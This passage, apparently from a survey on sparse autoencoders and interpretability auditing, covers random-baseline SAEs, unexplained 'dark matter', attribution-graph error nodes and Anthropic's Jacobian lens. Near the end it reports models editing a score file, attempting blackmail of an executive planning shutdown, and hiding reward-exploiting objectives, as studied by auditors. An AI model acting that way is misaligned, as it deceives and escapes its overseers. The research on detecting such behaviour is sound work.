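Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs in which some parts were kept at or near random values. They worked mainly with layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 73,728 features. One baseline fixed the features' directions at random values. Another kept the encoder's weights random, so that chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. A third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, let each direction move only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

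They compared these on variance explained, on how well a single feature could detect a concept, and on an editing test. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same. For BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features, the results were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
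| Soft-frozen directions | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Random guessing would score 0.50 on concept detection. In another test, a language model wrote a description of each feature, and a second model used that description to predict where the feature would be active. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Some soft-frozen features had sensible descriptions, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

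TopK's advantage on artificial data did not carry over to Gemma's activations, where its frozen versions also performed almost as well as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its earlier success was an artefact of the simple setup.

The paper's claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong for variance explained. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on editing. With completely random directions, variance explained fell from 85% to 57%, so learning does affect the score.

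The closest baseline also allows some learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has essentially no chance of lining up with a given true feature. But a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point, so training could give each feature a substantial learned part. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31, variance explained fell to 69%. Concept detection fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

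Even with these reservations, most of an 85% score is not evidence that training found the right directions, because an SAE whose directions had barely moved from random ones scored 79%. Ordinary training may also rely heavily on small adjustments to the starting directions. In one run, variance explained reached 80% after 5% of the training steps, when most directions were still close to where they had started, and it ended at 86%.

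Repeated training runs support the same conclusion. Delisle and Tan found that only 44–68% of a dictionary's features had a counterpart in another run, even after bypass. If two runs have the same score but half their features differ, at least one of the dictionaries contains many features that are not determined by the network alone.

#### Why no reconstruction formula can help

No reconstruction formula can fix this problem. Variance explained depends only on the activations and their reconstructions, and loss recovered, splice cost and KL divergence depend only on what the model does with those reconstructions. Each of these scores is therefore the same for two dictionaries that produce the same reconstructions from different features, however researchers weight the errors.

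A comparison with random baselines is more informative. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data as any new SAE, repeating the runs where possible, and reporting the gap on each test separately. A single percentage would again depend on the choice of baseline. In the table, training closes about 31% of the distance from the soft-frozen SAE to perfect reconstruction, but about 66% of the distance from random directions. Even a large gap shows only that training found some structure, so an auditor would still not know which features were missing.

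How much this matters depends on how the auditor uses the SAE. The features need to be right if the auditor searches the dictionary for one that represents deception, because the SAE might have no single feature for it. That isn't necessary if the auditor only runs the reconstruction in place of the model.

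## Whether the unexplained part is noise or working computation

Some researchers use "dark matter" to mean the part of a model's activations that an SAE doesn't explain, which can be large. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained left 12–33% of the variance unexplained, even outside the direction that massive activations dominate.

An auditor can ignore the unexplained part if later layers don't use it, and an SAE that explains 80% of the variance might then still capture everything that matters at that layer. If later layers do use it, searching the SAE's features leaves part of the model's computation unexamined and can't reveal anything that exists only in the unexplained part.

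The remainder can also contain errors that the SAE introduces. If the activation is (1, 0) and the SAE returns (1, 0.5), the remainder is (0, −0.5), although the model never computed anything in the second direction. Splicing in this reconstruction could raise the loss without hiding anything from the auditor. An auditor therefore can't tell from the increase in loss alone whether the SAE has lost part of the model's computation or added something to it.

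### Comparison with random errors

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. For each activation he took from the residual stream of GPT-2 small, he chose a random point as far from the activation as its SAE reconstruction was. The reconstruction and the random point therefore have the same squared error and the same variance explained. But replacing activations with their reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing them with the random points, measured by KL divergence.

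The whole distribution of divergences was higher, so a few extreme tokens did not cause the gap. A gap of more than a factor of two remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token, so errors building up across the text did not cause it either. At individual tokens, though, many reconstructions were about as disruptive as random points, and many others were far worse. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

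SAEs may systematically lose things the model needs, but the random points may also have been too mild a comparison. An activation in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and a uniformly random error spreads evenly across them. If later layers responded to only 100 of those dimensions, about 13% of the random error's squared length would lie along them. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an SAE's errors probably do too, so more of each error would lie in directions the model is sensitive to.

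In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reran the test with more realistic errors. They generated artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones, and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the error. In another version, they used the difference between two real activations from other text. Uniformly random errors again did much less damage than the SAE's errors, but the realistic errors generally did about as much damage as the SAE's. The results were nearly the same at layer 6 but differed more at some other layers. They did not explain this variation.

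In a related experiment, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations gradually towards a target. A model's output hardly changes near a real activation, and the paper found the same stability around reconstructions. The model seems to respond to reconstructions mostly as it does to its own activations. A small systematic difference remained, which the paper interprets as a sign of some information loss.

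So SAE errors no longer look unusually harmful for their size, but they may still be more than noise. Two real activations differ by whatever the model represented in one text and not in the other, and an SAE error that does as much damage as that difference could consist of similar content. But the artificial activations, which share only the overall statistics of real ones, did about as much damage, so the test can't show that the errors contain anything meaningful.

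### Errors that a linear formula can predict

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure in the remainder itself. They tried to predict it from the original activation x with a linear formula:

predicted remainder = B × x + b

B is a table of fixed weights and b is a constant vector. The predicted part is called linear error, and the rest is called nonlinear error.

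In the toy case from the beginning, the SAE always lost the third number. The error was (0, 0, 1) or (0, 0, −1). Its only nonzero entry is the third number, so a linear formula predicts it perfectly. A concept with no feature in the dictionary should leave this kind of error.

Suppose another SAE leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 1) when the first and third numbers have the same sign and (0, 0, −1) when their signs differ. On the same four tokens, no linear formula predicts any of the remainder, even though this simple rule describes it exactly. Nonlinear error therefore need not be random. An SAE always gives the same output for the same activation, so in principle the activation determines the whole remainder.

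Engels and colleagues tested public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted the formula on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It predicted 15–72% of the variation in the remainder, depending on the SAE. A separate formula predicted 70–95% of the variation in the remainder's squared length, which is the SAE's squared reconstruction error on each token.

Engels and colleagues summarise the first result by saying that the formula predicts about half of the error. But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that they averaged the scores for the individual numbers in the vector, which does not give the share of the total variance predicted. Suppose the error has nine times as much variance in one number as in another, and the formula predicts 20% of the variance in the first and 80% in the second. The average score is 50%, but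 the formula predicts only 26% of the total variance.

Some predictability is also expected. If an SAE always returned zero, its error would be the whole activation, which a linear formula could predict perfectly. Real SAEs can leave a weaker copy of the activation in the error if their reconstructions are too short. Gemma Scope's reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations, so shrinkage does not fully explain the predictability.

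The two kinds of error differed slightly. Engels and colleagues took one Gemma SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each error. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. The first SAE's features were also about five percentage points more interpretable in an automated test. The squared length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict with a linear formula. Such a formula should work fairly well if an error is a sum of features at nearly right angles, because the error's squared length is then roughly the sum of the features' squared strengths. Engels and colleagues therefore think the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could still learn.

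Both kinds of error affect the model's output. When the researchers added either one back to the reconstruction, the loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of the part they restored. But the nonlinear error could still consist largely of the SAE's own mistakes. The journal version, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, proposes that such "introduced error" makes up part of the remainder. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the method for separating introduced error from the rest relies on the assumption that a linear formula can't predict introduced error.

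### What larger dictionaries leave behind

Linear error shrinks as dictionaries grow. The nonlinear error stayed at about the same share of the activation's variance in a middle layer of each Gemma model, with the number of active features held roughly fixed. It fell somewhat in other layers, where there were fewer SAEs to compare.

The medical SAEs described earlier show a similar pattern. O'Neill and colleagues found that, on medical text, these SAEs left a smaller remainder than Gemma Scope did, and more of that remainder was nonlinear. Gemma Scope's remainder contained more linear structure, some of which the medical SAEs had learned to represent. This is fairly direct evidence that part of a general dictionary's remainder is ordinary content that the dictionary was too small to include.

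For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^(−0.317)

The formula gives an unexplained variance of 31% for 16,000 features, 22% for a million and 19% for a billion. If the formula is right, SAEs of this kind would leave at least 18.6% unexplained, however large they were.

Gao and colleagues had already found a similar floor and suggested that activations might contain a dense, noise-like component. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports scaling exponents for their work, which imply that a dictionary ten times larger reduces the error by about 9% on random noise, compared with about 45% on activations from GPT-2 small. The error from a noise-like component would therefore shrink so slowly as dictionaries grow that it would look almost like a floor.

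Structure that doesn't suit the dictionary could also slow progress. The survey describes a model that represents the number of characters in a line as a position along a curve. Suppose such positions were spread evenly around a circle, and an SAE covered them with eight evenly spaced features, using one at a time. Its best reconstruction would miss about 5% of the variance, or about 1.3% with 16 features. An auditor could read the approximate count from the features, but the detail the model needed for an exact count would be in the unexplained remainder.

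The floor is an extrapolation beyond the dictionaries tested, and it applies to one way of building them. SAEs with more active features had less nonlinear error. Improving how the SAE chose its features for each activation reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. Reconstructions from the attention and feedforward components of the previous layer predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error, so they might help researchers trace some of it.

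The persistence of errors on particular tokens may matter more to an auditor than the floor. Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly had high reconstruction error in the same contexts as smaller ones. If a dictionary reconstructs some kind of suspicious text badly, a larger dictionary probably will too.

### Error nodes in traced computations

Anthropic's attribution graphs show where the unexplained part enters a computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used them in *Circuit Tracing* to trace how a model chose its next token on a particular prompt. They replaced the model's feedforward networks with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a component's output from its input. A feature in one layer of their transcoder can contribute to the outputs of all later layers.

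Their best transcoder for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original model on only 50% of the test prompts, which excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted very confidently. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore added the difference between each original output and its reconstruction to the graph as an error node. The graph then matches the original output exactly, but that match is no evidence of understanding because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss.

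In the graph, a feature's incoming connections show what activated it, but an error node has only outgoing connections. Researchers can see that an error node affected the output but not where it came from, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their completeness score, which averaged 80%, is the share of input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or the prompt rather than error nodes, weighted by each node's importance. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt. It averaged 61%, and the other 39% traces back to error nodes.

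A rough calculation connects the two scores. The average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps. If researchers can explain 80% of the influence at each step, they can trace about 0.8^2.3, or 60%, of the influence back to the prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost as high at 78%, but the average path had 3.7 steps. The same calculation gives 40%, close to the measured score of 37%. By this calculation, researchers could trace only 11% of the influence through a ten-step chain at 80% per step, so long internal reasoning would be hard to follow.

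The 39% is not a share of variance or of loss, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns against treating such figures as interchangeable. The 39% also leaves out a major part of the computation, because the graphs take the model's attention patterns as given and so don't explain why the model moved information from one position to another.

The unexplained part is much larger for some prompts than the average. In one example, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. They did not find this surprising, because the prompt was very unlike ordinary text. But an auditor might want to investigate disguised requests like this one.

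In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the same method on Claude 3.5 Haiku and judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In about half of the rhyming poems they studied, they found features for a planned rhyme before the model had begun the line. In the other poems, the model might not have planned ahead, or the transcoder might have lacked features for the planned words. An auditor who found no features for a deceptive plan would likewise not know whether the model had no such plan or the transcoder had missed it.

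Researchers can also test error nodes by deleting them. The survey describes earlier work on circuits made of SAE features, in which deleting the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while deleting those for attention and feedforward outputs did less damage. The features clearly weren't enough by themselves. But an error node may correct an SAE's mistake as well as restore missing information, so the result of deleting it is ambiguous in the same way as the rise in loss when an SAE's reconstruction is spliced into the model.

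### Information about harmful intent

Testing for a particular piece of information avoids some of this ambiguity. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on SAEs that included training probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but only asked, for example, how many words it had. The hardest test used different datasets and new jailbreaks.

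Each probe's score is the probability that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. A probe on the original activations scored about 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower, so it would put about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, instead of about one in 1,000. Training the SAE further on chats reduced the gap to 0.039.

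On familiar kinds of prompts, the gap was less than 0.003. An auditor who ran only that test would have concluded that the SAE preserved nearly all the information about harmful intent.

Smith and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the SAE discards relevant information. But the gap might overstate the loss, because both probes were trained on familiar prompts, and the reconstruction could have kept the information while making a less reliable clue easier to learn. Either way, a score of about 0.95 is far better than guessing, so much of the information survived.

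Searching for a feature that represented harmful intent worked less well. Probes that used a single feature could not fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes on the original activations. Perhaps the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a simple combination of concepts, or the SAE lacked some of the necessary features, or it represented misleading clues as clearly as real ones. The features did help the researchers find misleading clues. For example, one feature responded to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other differences before the final tests, which probably helped the probes on the original activations too.

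This test was about what a user wanted, and a model's own dispositions might be easier or harder to reconstruct. On behaviour more generally, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that the unexplained remainder can carry enough information to produce a behaviour.

### Whether a danger is likely to be there

An auditor should therefore assume that the remainder contains some working computation, even if part of it is noise or the SAE's own error. But most of what a language model computes is harmless, and the same may be true of the remainder. The missing medical concepts, for example, were useful to the model and harmless.

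The size of the unexplained part doesn't determine how worried an auditor should be. Under the assumptions used earlier for the team that examined 30% of a model, tracing 61% and finding nothing would lower a 10% suspicion of a hidden objective to about 4.2%. But if the objective acts mainly on unusual prompts, where the auditor can trace only 10%, the suspicion would fall only to about 9.1%. The malware example makes the second case plausible. However, a model that reasoned about its objective constantly would give a dictionary many chances to learn the relevant features.

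Researchers could investigate this in models with planted objectives by training a probe on the remainder alone and checking whether it detects an objective that a search of the features misses. A similar test would be useful for parts of the activation that seem closely tied to behaviour, such as J-space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that researchers have compared the directions of SAE features with J-space, but that this does not test whether a reconstruction preserves the J-space part of an activation.

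## Whether important computation can occupy little variance

In the toy case, the third number determined every prediction but accounted for only 1/26 of the variance. The best evidence that something similar happens in a large production model comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study Anthropic published in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the concepts Claude Sonnet 4.5 can report and reason with are in J-space, a part of the activation that never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance.

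### The Jacobian lens

The method finds the directions in an activation that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. It uses the Jacobian, a table of how much a small change in each input to a calculation changes each output.

The researchers ran the model on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. For each layer and token position, they calculated how a tiny change to each number in the activation would change the final layer's vectors at that position and all later ones. They averaged the results over positions and texts, which left one table, J, for each layer. They then combined J with the unembedding, a fixed table U that the model uses to turn a final-layer vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. For an activation h,

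word scores = U × rescale(J × h)

where "rescale" stands for the model's usual normalisation. Researchers sort the scores and read the words at the top. Each row of U × J is a lens vector, a direction in the activation that corresponds to one token.

The averaging picks out general tendencies. Suppose a small step along some direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in half of all contexts and by 1 in the other half. The average effect is 1.5, so the lens associates the direction with "spider". If the step instead raised the score by 2 in half the contexts and lowered it by 2 in the others, the average would be zero, and the lens would miss the direction even though it affects the output every time. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours coherent directions, roughly those along which small changes grow most and do so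 consistently.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model outputs "8". In the middle layers, the lens lists "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. An older method, the logit lens, applies U to the activation without J. It often produces the same words in later layers but mostly noise in earlier ones.

### How much of an activation lies in J-space

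A model has more lens vectors than its activations have dimensions, so adding up enough of them could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit J-space to sums of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative strengths. They split each activation by searching for the closest such sum. That sum is the J-space part of the activation, and the remainder is the other part. The procedure resembles an SAE whose dictionary consists of lens vectors.

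In the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors were typically active above chance. Together they explained at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

J-space also held a small share of the variance for individual concepts. The researchers computed a vector for each concept by recording the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, then subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of this vector, built from 16 lens vectors, held a median of 6–7% of its variance.

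An SAE that explains 90% of the variance could therefore lose all of a J-space part that holds 10% of it. One that explains 99% could lose at most a tenth of that part, but this might include all of a particular concept's share. If a concept accounts for 2% of an activation's variance and 6.5% of that lies in J-space, the concept's J-space part holds 0.13% of the total, so an SAE that explains 99.8% of the variance could still miss it.

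### Swapping concepts

Gurnee and colleagues tested which part the model uses by asking it to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. Before the model answered, they swapped the lens vector for its choice with the vector for another item, for example replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby". The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. When they swapped only the J-space parts of the two concept vectors, the new item reached the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

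That 5% could still depend on J-space, because later layers might recognise the concept from the rest of the vector and write it back into J-space. To block this route, the researchers held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in every layer and at every position, and the success rate fell to zero.

The researchers scaled all the changes to the same length, so these percentages don't compare the two parts at their natural lengths. A part with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the whole vector's length, so it had to be scaled up much more than the rest. The experiment shows that J-space directions have more effect than the rest at equal length, but not how much the J-space part contributes at its natural length.

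The test is also somewhat circular, since the researchers chose lens vectors for their effect on words and then measured which word the model output. A second experiment is more convincing because it tested concepts the model used without naming them in its output. In the spider example, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the concept produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

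The researchers then built vectors for unspoken concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. The J-space part accounted for 10–15% of these vectors' variance. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the rest of the vector did so 28% of the time, and 6% of the time when the J-space coordinates were held fixed.

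Neel Nanda, who reviewed the study publicly at Anthropic's request, found the experiments on multi-step reasoning especially compelling. He considered a simpler explanation of how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" The model might combine a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city and arrive at Paris without first identifying France. If so, swapping the intermediate concept (France) and swapping the answer (Paris) should work at about the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which Nanda thought made the simpler explanation unlikely. However, when he and two colleagues repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

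### Removing J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also tested what the model could do without J-space. At each position, over a range of layers, they removed the activation's components along the ten most active lens vectors. They left alone any vector whose word was among the ten most likely next tokens, to disrupt the model's reasoning rather than simply stop it from saying its answer.

Accuracy on multi-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero when they did this over the widest range of layers. Scores for multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. On summarisation, translation, analogies and sonnets, the altered Sonnet 4.5 did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, perhaps because it had less to keep track of internally.

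Performance on open-ended trivia questions also fell below Haiku's. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore oversimplifies when it lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve J-space.

At most positions in ordinary text, removing J-space changed the next-token prediction far less than it did on multi-step questions. Loss recovered could therefore understate the importance of J-space too. If an explanation omitted J-space, the average loss might rise only modestly even though the model lost most of its ability to reason silently through several steps.

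In another experiment, the researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that seemed most specialised in copying J-space content between positions. This changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads. But the model's success rate at reporting a concept they had inserted into its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads did not reduce that rate.

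### What an auditor could read there

These results give auditors a reason to distrust variance as a measure of importance. They also suggest a strategy that takes less work than trying to explain the whole activation. If a model's silent reasoning passes through a small part of the activation that researchers can identify, reading that part might reveal more about the model's plans than explaining several more percentage points of variance. Using the lens takes one matrix multiplication per layer, followed by the unembedding, and produces a list of words.

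In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. The lens listed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values.

The researchers also used a test in which Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens listed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the lens vectors for words related to tests and fiction. The share of runs in which it said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%.

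Nanda was more cautious about this result, because removing those vectors might only stop the model from writing words like "test" in its reasoning, and what it writes affects what it does next. He still thought the lens was clearly useful for generating hypotheses about what a model is doing, but less useful for confirming them, and he wanted more data on false positives.

### What the lens misses

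An auditor who read only J-space would miss some of the model's computation, partly because each lens vector corresponds to a single token. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the lens could show only "black". The researchers built an experimental version for longer words and phrases, but it sometimes showed the model's answer too early and missed the intermediate steps.

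Nanda's replication suggests that the lens misses more than long words because it can only show single tokens. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the lens when the model read sentences whose genre or context was unclear, such as the first line of a poem. Pushing the activations away from them made the model worse at working out the context, though he described this result as preliminary. He suspects that English-language models represent similar ideas that the lens can't show because no single English token names them.

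The lens is an approximation even for single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in simple factual prompts. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps produced the right new answer, but none of the 48 number swaps did. The model might handle small numbers outside J-space, or it might represent them along directions that differ from the lens vectors. An auditor couldn't tell which from the failed swaps alone.

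A word's rank in the lens is also a poor indicator of whether it belongs to J-space as the study defines it. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.24 between a concept's rank and its strength in the sum of lens vectors. That strength was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. Most of Anthropic's audit examples rely on the ranking, while its variance shares come from the sum. The 10% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of an activation an auditor examines by reading the top words.

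Other researchers have begun to refine the lens and test it on other models. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a linear approximation of the rest of the network and proposes a correction that makes it better at finding intermediate concepts. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the lens on a smaller model, Minerva-7B, where the Jacobian lens flagged 25 prompts as cases of suppressed knowledge and the logit lens flagged 21. It also found the Jacobian lens more useful for reading activations than for changing behaviour.

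The most serious limitation for an audit is that the model does a great deal without J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French and, when asked for an author who wrote in the same language, named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

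So information outside J-space can determine what a model does even while the model misreports it. The researchers warn that a harmful behaviour might become automatic in the same way if training reinforced it enough. They don't think monitoring J-space is enough to detect misalignment, and they can't predict which tasks will use it.

### Where the variance goes instead

In some models, the directions with the most variance have little effect. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions held 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2 small. Fixing the activations at their averages along both directions did not raise the loss. But keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions, which held 99% of the variance, raised the loss from about 3.4 to 5.6 nats.

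Quemy also pushed activations a fixed distance along different directions and measured the change in the predictions. The average KL divergence was 0.12 nats for the eight directions with the most variance, 0.56 for eight random directions and 6.0 for eight directions chosen using a sensitivity calculation. This fits Braun and colleagues' earlier finding about the largest direction in layer 10 of the same model.

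*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports an even larger effect in GPT-2's middle layers, where keeping about 95% of the variance raised the loss from roughly 3.9 to 8.1 nats. Salfati's explanation is less convincing, because it defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it, and Salfati finds that sensitivity is about the same in every direction. By that definition, the directions with the most variance would be the most important.

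Variance isn't misleading in every model. Quemy found that in the final layers of a small Pythia model and a Qwen2.5 model, choosing directions by variance preserved the models' predictions about as well as choosing them by their effect on the output.

More importantly for an audit, no small fixed set of directions was enough. In all six models, Quemy had to keep 70–90% of the final layer's dimensions to stay within about 0.05 nats of the original loss. These are upper bounds, since a better compression method might need fewer. The number needed also varied between tokens. In GPT-2 small, eight dimensions were enough to predict 34% of tokens, but 39% needed more than 128, and rare tokens tended to need the most.

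This is compatible with a small J-space. Only about 25 lens vectors are active at once, but a different 25 may be active on the next token, and together the lens vectors spread across most of the residual stream. An auditor can read a short list of words at each position but can't pick a few directions in advance and ignore the rest.

The parts that matter to one task can also be a minority of what an SAE reconstructs. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined an SAE on a task where the model must predict which person's name comes next. The SAE explained 99.7% of the variance in the activation at the final position, but the 15 features that seemed to carry information about the names explained only 30.7%. The remaining variance might be irrelevant to the task, or it might include information about the names that those features don't capture.

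### Features that are active and features that change the output

A larger dictionary usually explains more variance, but its additional features may have little effect on behaviour. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared seven dictionaries, ranging from 16,384 to about a million features, for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. They counted a feature as active if it appeared on more than one token in 10,000. They estimated each feature's effect on the output by multiplying its activation by a gradient, much as Olmo and colleagues did when choosing which features to keep.

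From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the number of active features grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, while the number that noticeably affected the output grew 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. The share with a noticeable effect therefore fell from about 2% to 0.6%.

Sarkar and Deka set the threshold so that exactly the top 2% of features in the smallest dictionary would pass, so the initial 2% is not a discovery about the model. They then kept the threshold fixed for the larger dictionaries. The growth rate also depends on the threshold. At a tenth of the original threshold, the number of influential features grew 21-fold, faster than the number of active ones. The result failed a robustness test they had specified in advance, which required growth below tenfold at four of five thresholds, because it met that limit at only three.

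The result also depended on using dictionaries with similar numbers of active features per token. In a set of dictionaries without that control, the number of influential features rose from 328 to 28,801. The study is reasonable evidence that many added features have weak effects, but not that a fixed 2% of features account for all the effects.

More worryingly for an audit, Sarkar and Deka also found that features that were active less often were more likely to be influential in three of the four types of SAE they compared. The exception was TopK, whose selection rule ties how often a feature is active to how strong it is. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues found that in the later part of the layers they studied, SAE features aligned with J-space were active less often than average but more strongly.

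As the tests on artificial data suggested, rare features are also the ones a dictionary is most likely to lack. In 2024, Anthropic researchers compared three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had a feature. A concept was more likely than not to have one once its frequency in the training data reached roughly one divided by the number of features that were ever active. The largest dictionary had about 12 million such features, so its cutoff was around one in 12 million. By this rule, a concept's chance of getting a feature depends on how often it appears in the training data, not on how the model uses it.

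A feature's measured influence also depends on the text used. Sarkar and Deka checked their method against 56 features that earlier researchers had linked to subject–verb agreement in a small Pythia model. On prompts designed to test agreement, the top 5% of features by influence included 55 of the 56. On general text, the method recovered only 4% of them. An auditor who ranked features by influence on general text would have missed nearly all of these features, even though agreement is common in English.

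### Misbehaviour that was easy to find

Some dangerous computation is fairly easy to detect. Probes detected the 2024 backdoor, and Gurnee and colleagues give two more examples, from models that other researchers had trained to misbehave.

One model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The lens listed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words at the start of the model's responses, even to "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word for the misaligned model, so how easily the objective could be detected depended on the tool.

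The other model had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens often showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the model's responses, but almost never did for a comparison model. These words were already common after the model had trained on documents describing how to cheat, before it practised cheating, so they may partly reflect the subject of its training rather than an intention to deceive. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed no sign of a problem.

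Nanda was very impressed by the first result but not by the second, because he suspected that this kind of broad misalignment has a prominent direction that many methods could find. He also cautioned that training a model to have a narrow flaw can make it constantly represent the subject of that training. A disposition that arose on its own might be much less conspicuous.

Neither experiment measured how much variance the misbehaviour accounted for. A word can rank high in the lens even if its direction accounts for little of the activation's variance. These cases show that a planted objective can be easy to detect, but an SAE with a high score could still have left it out.

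Subtler behaviour was harder to detect when a commenter on Nanda's review tested the lens on Qwen2.5-7B. The commenter used the lens to identify cases where the model followed a hint without mentioning the hint. The lens scored 0.75 on new examples, compared with 0.69 for a method that used only word frequencies. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance for calling the lens better.

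## Whether better scores make better audits

A score that misses some important computation could still be a useful guide if auditors learn more from explanations with higher scores. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) allow the most direct test of this, because researchers train them to raise variance explained and auditors read their output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the version that Anthropic uses in its audits.

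### How a natural language autoencoder learns

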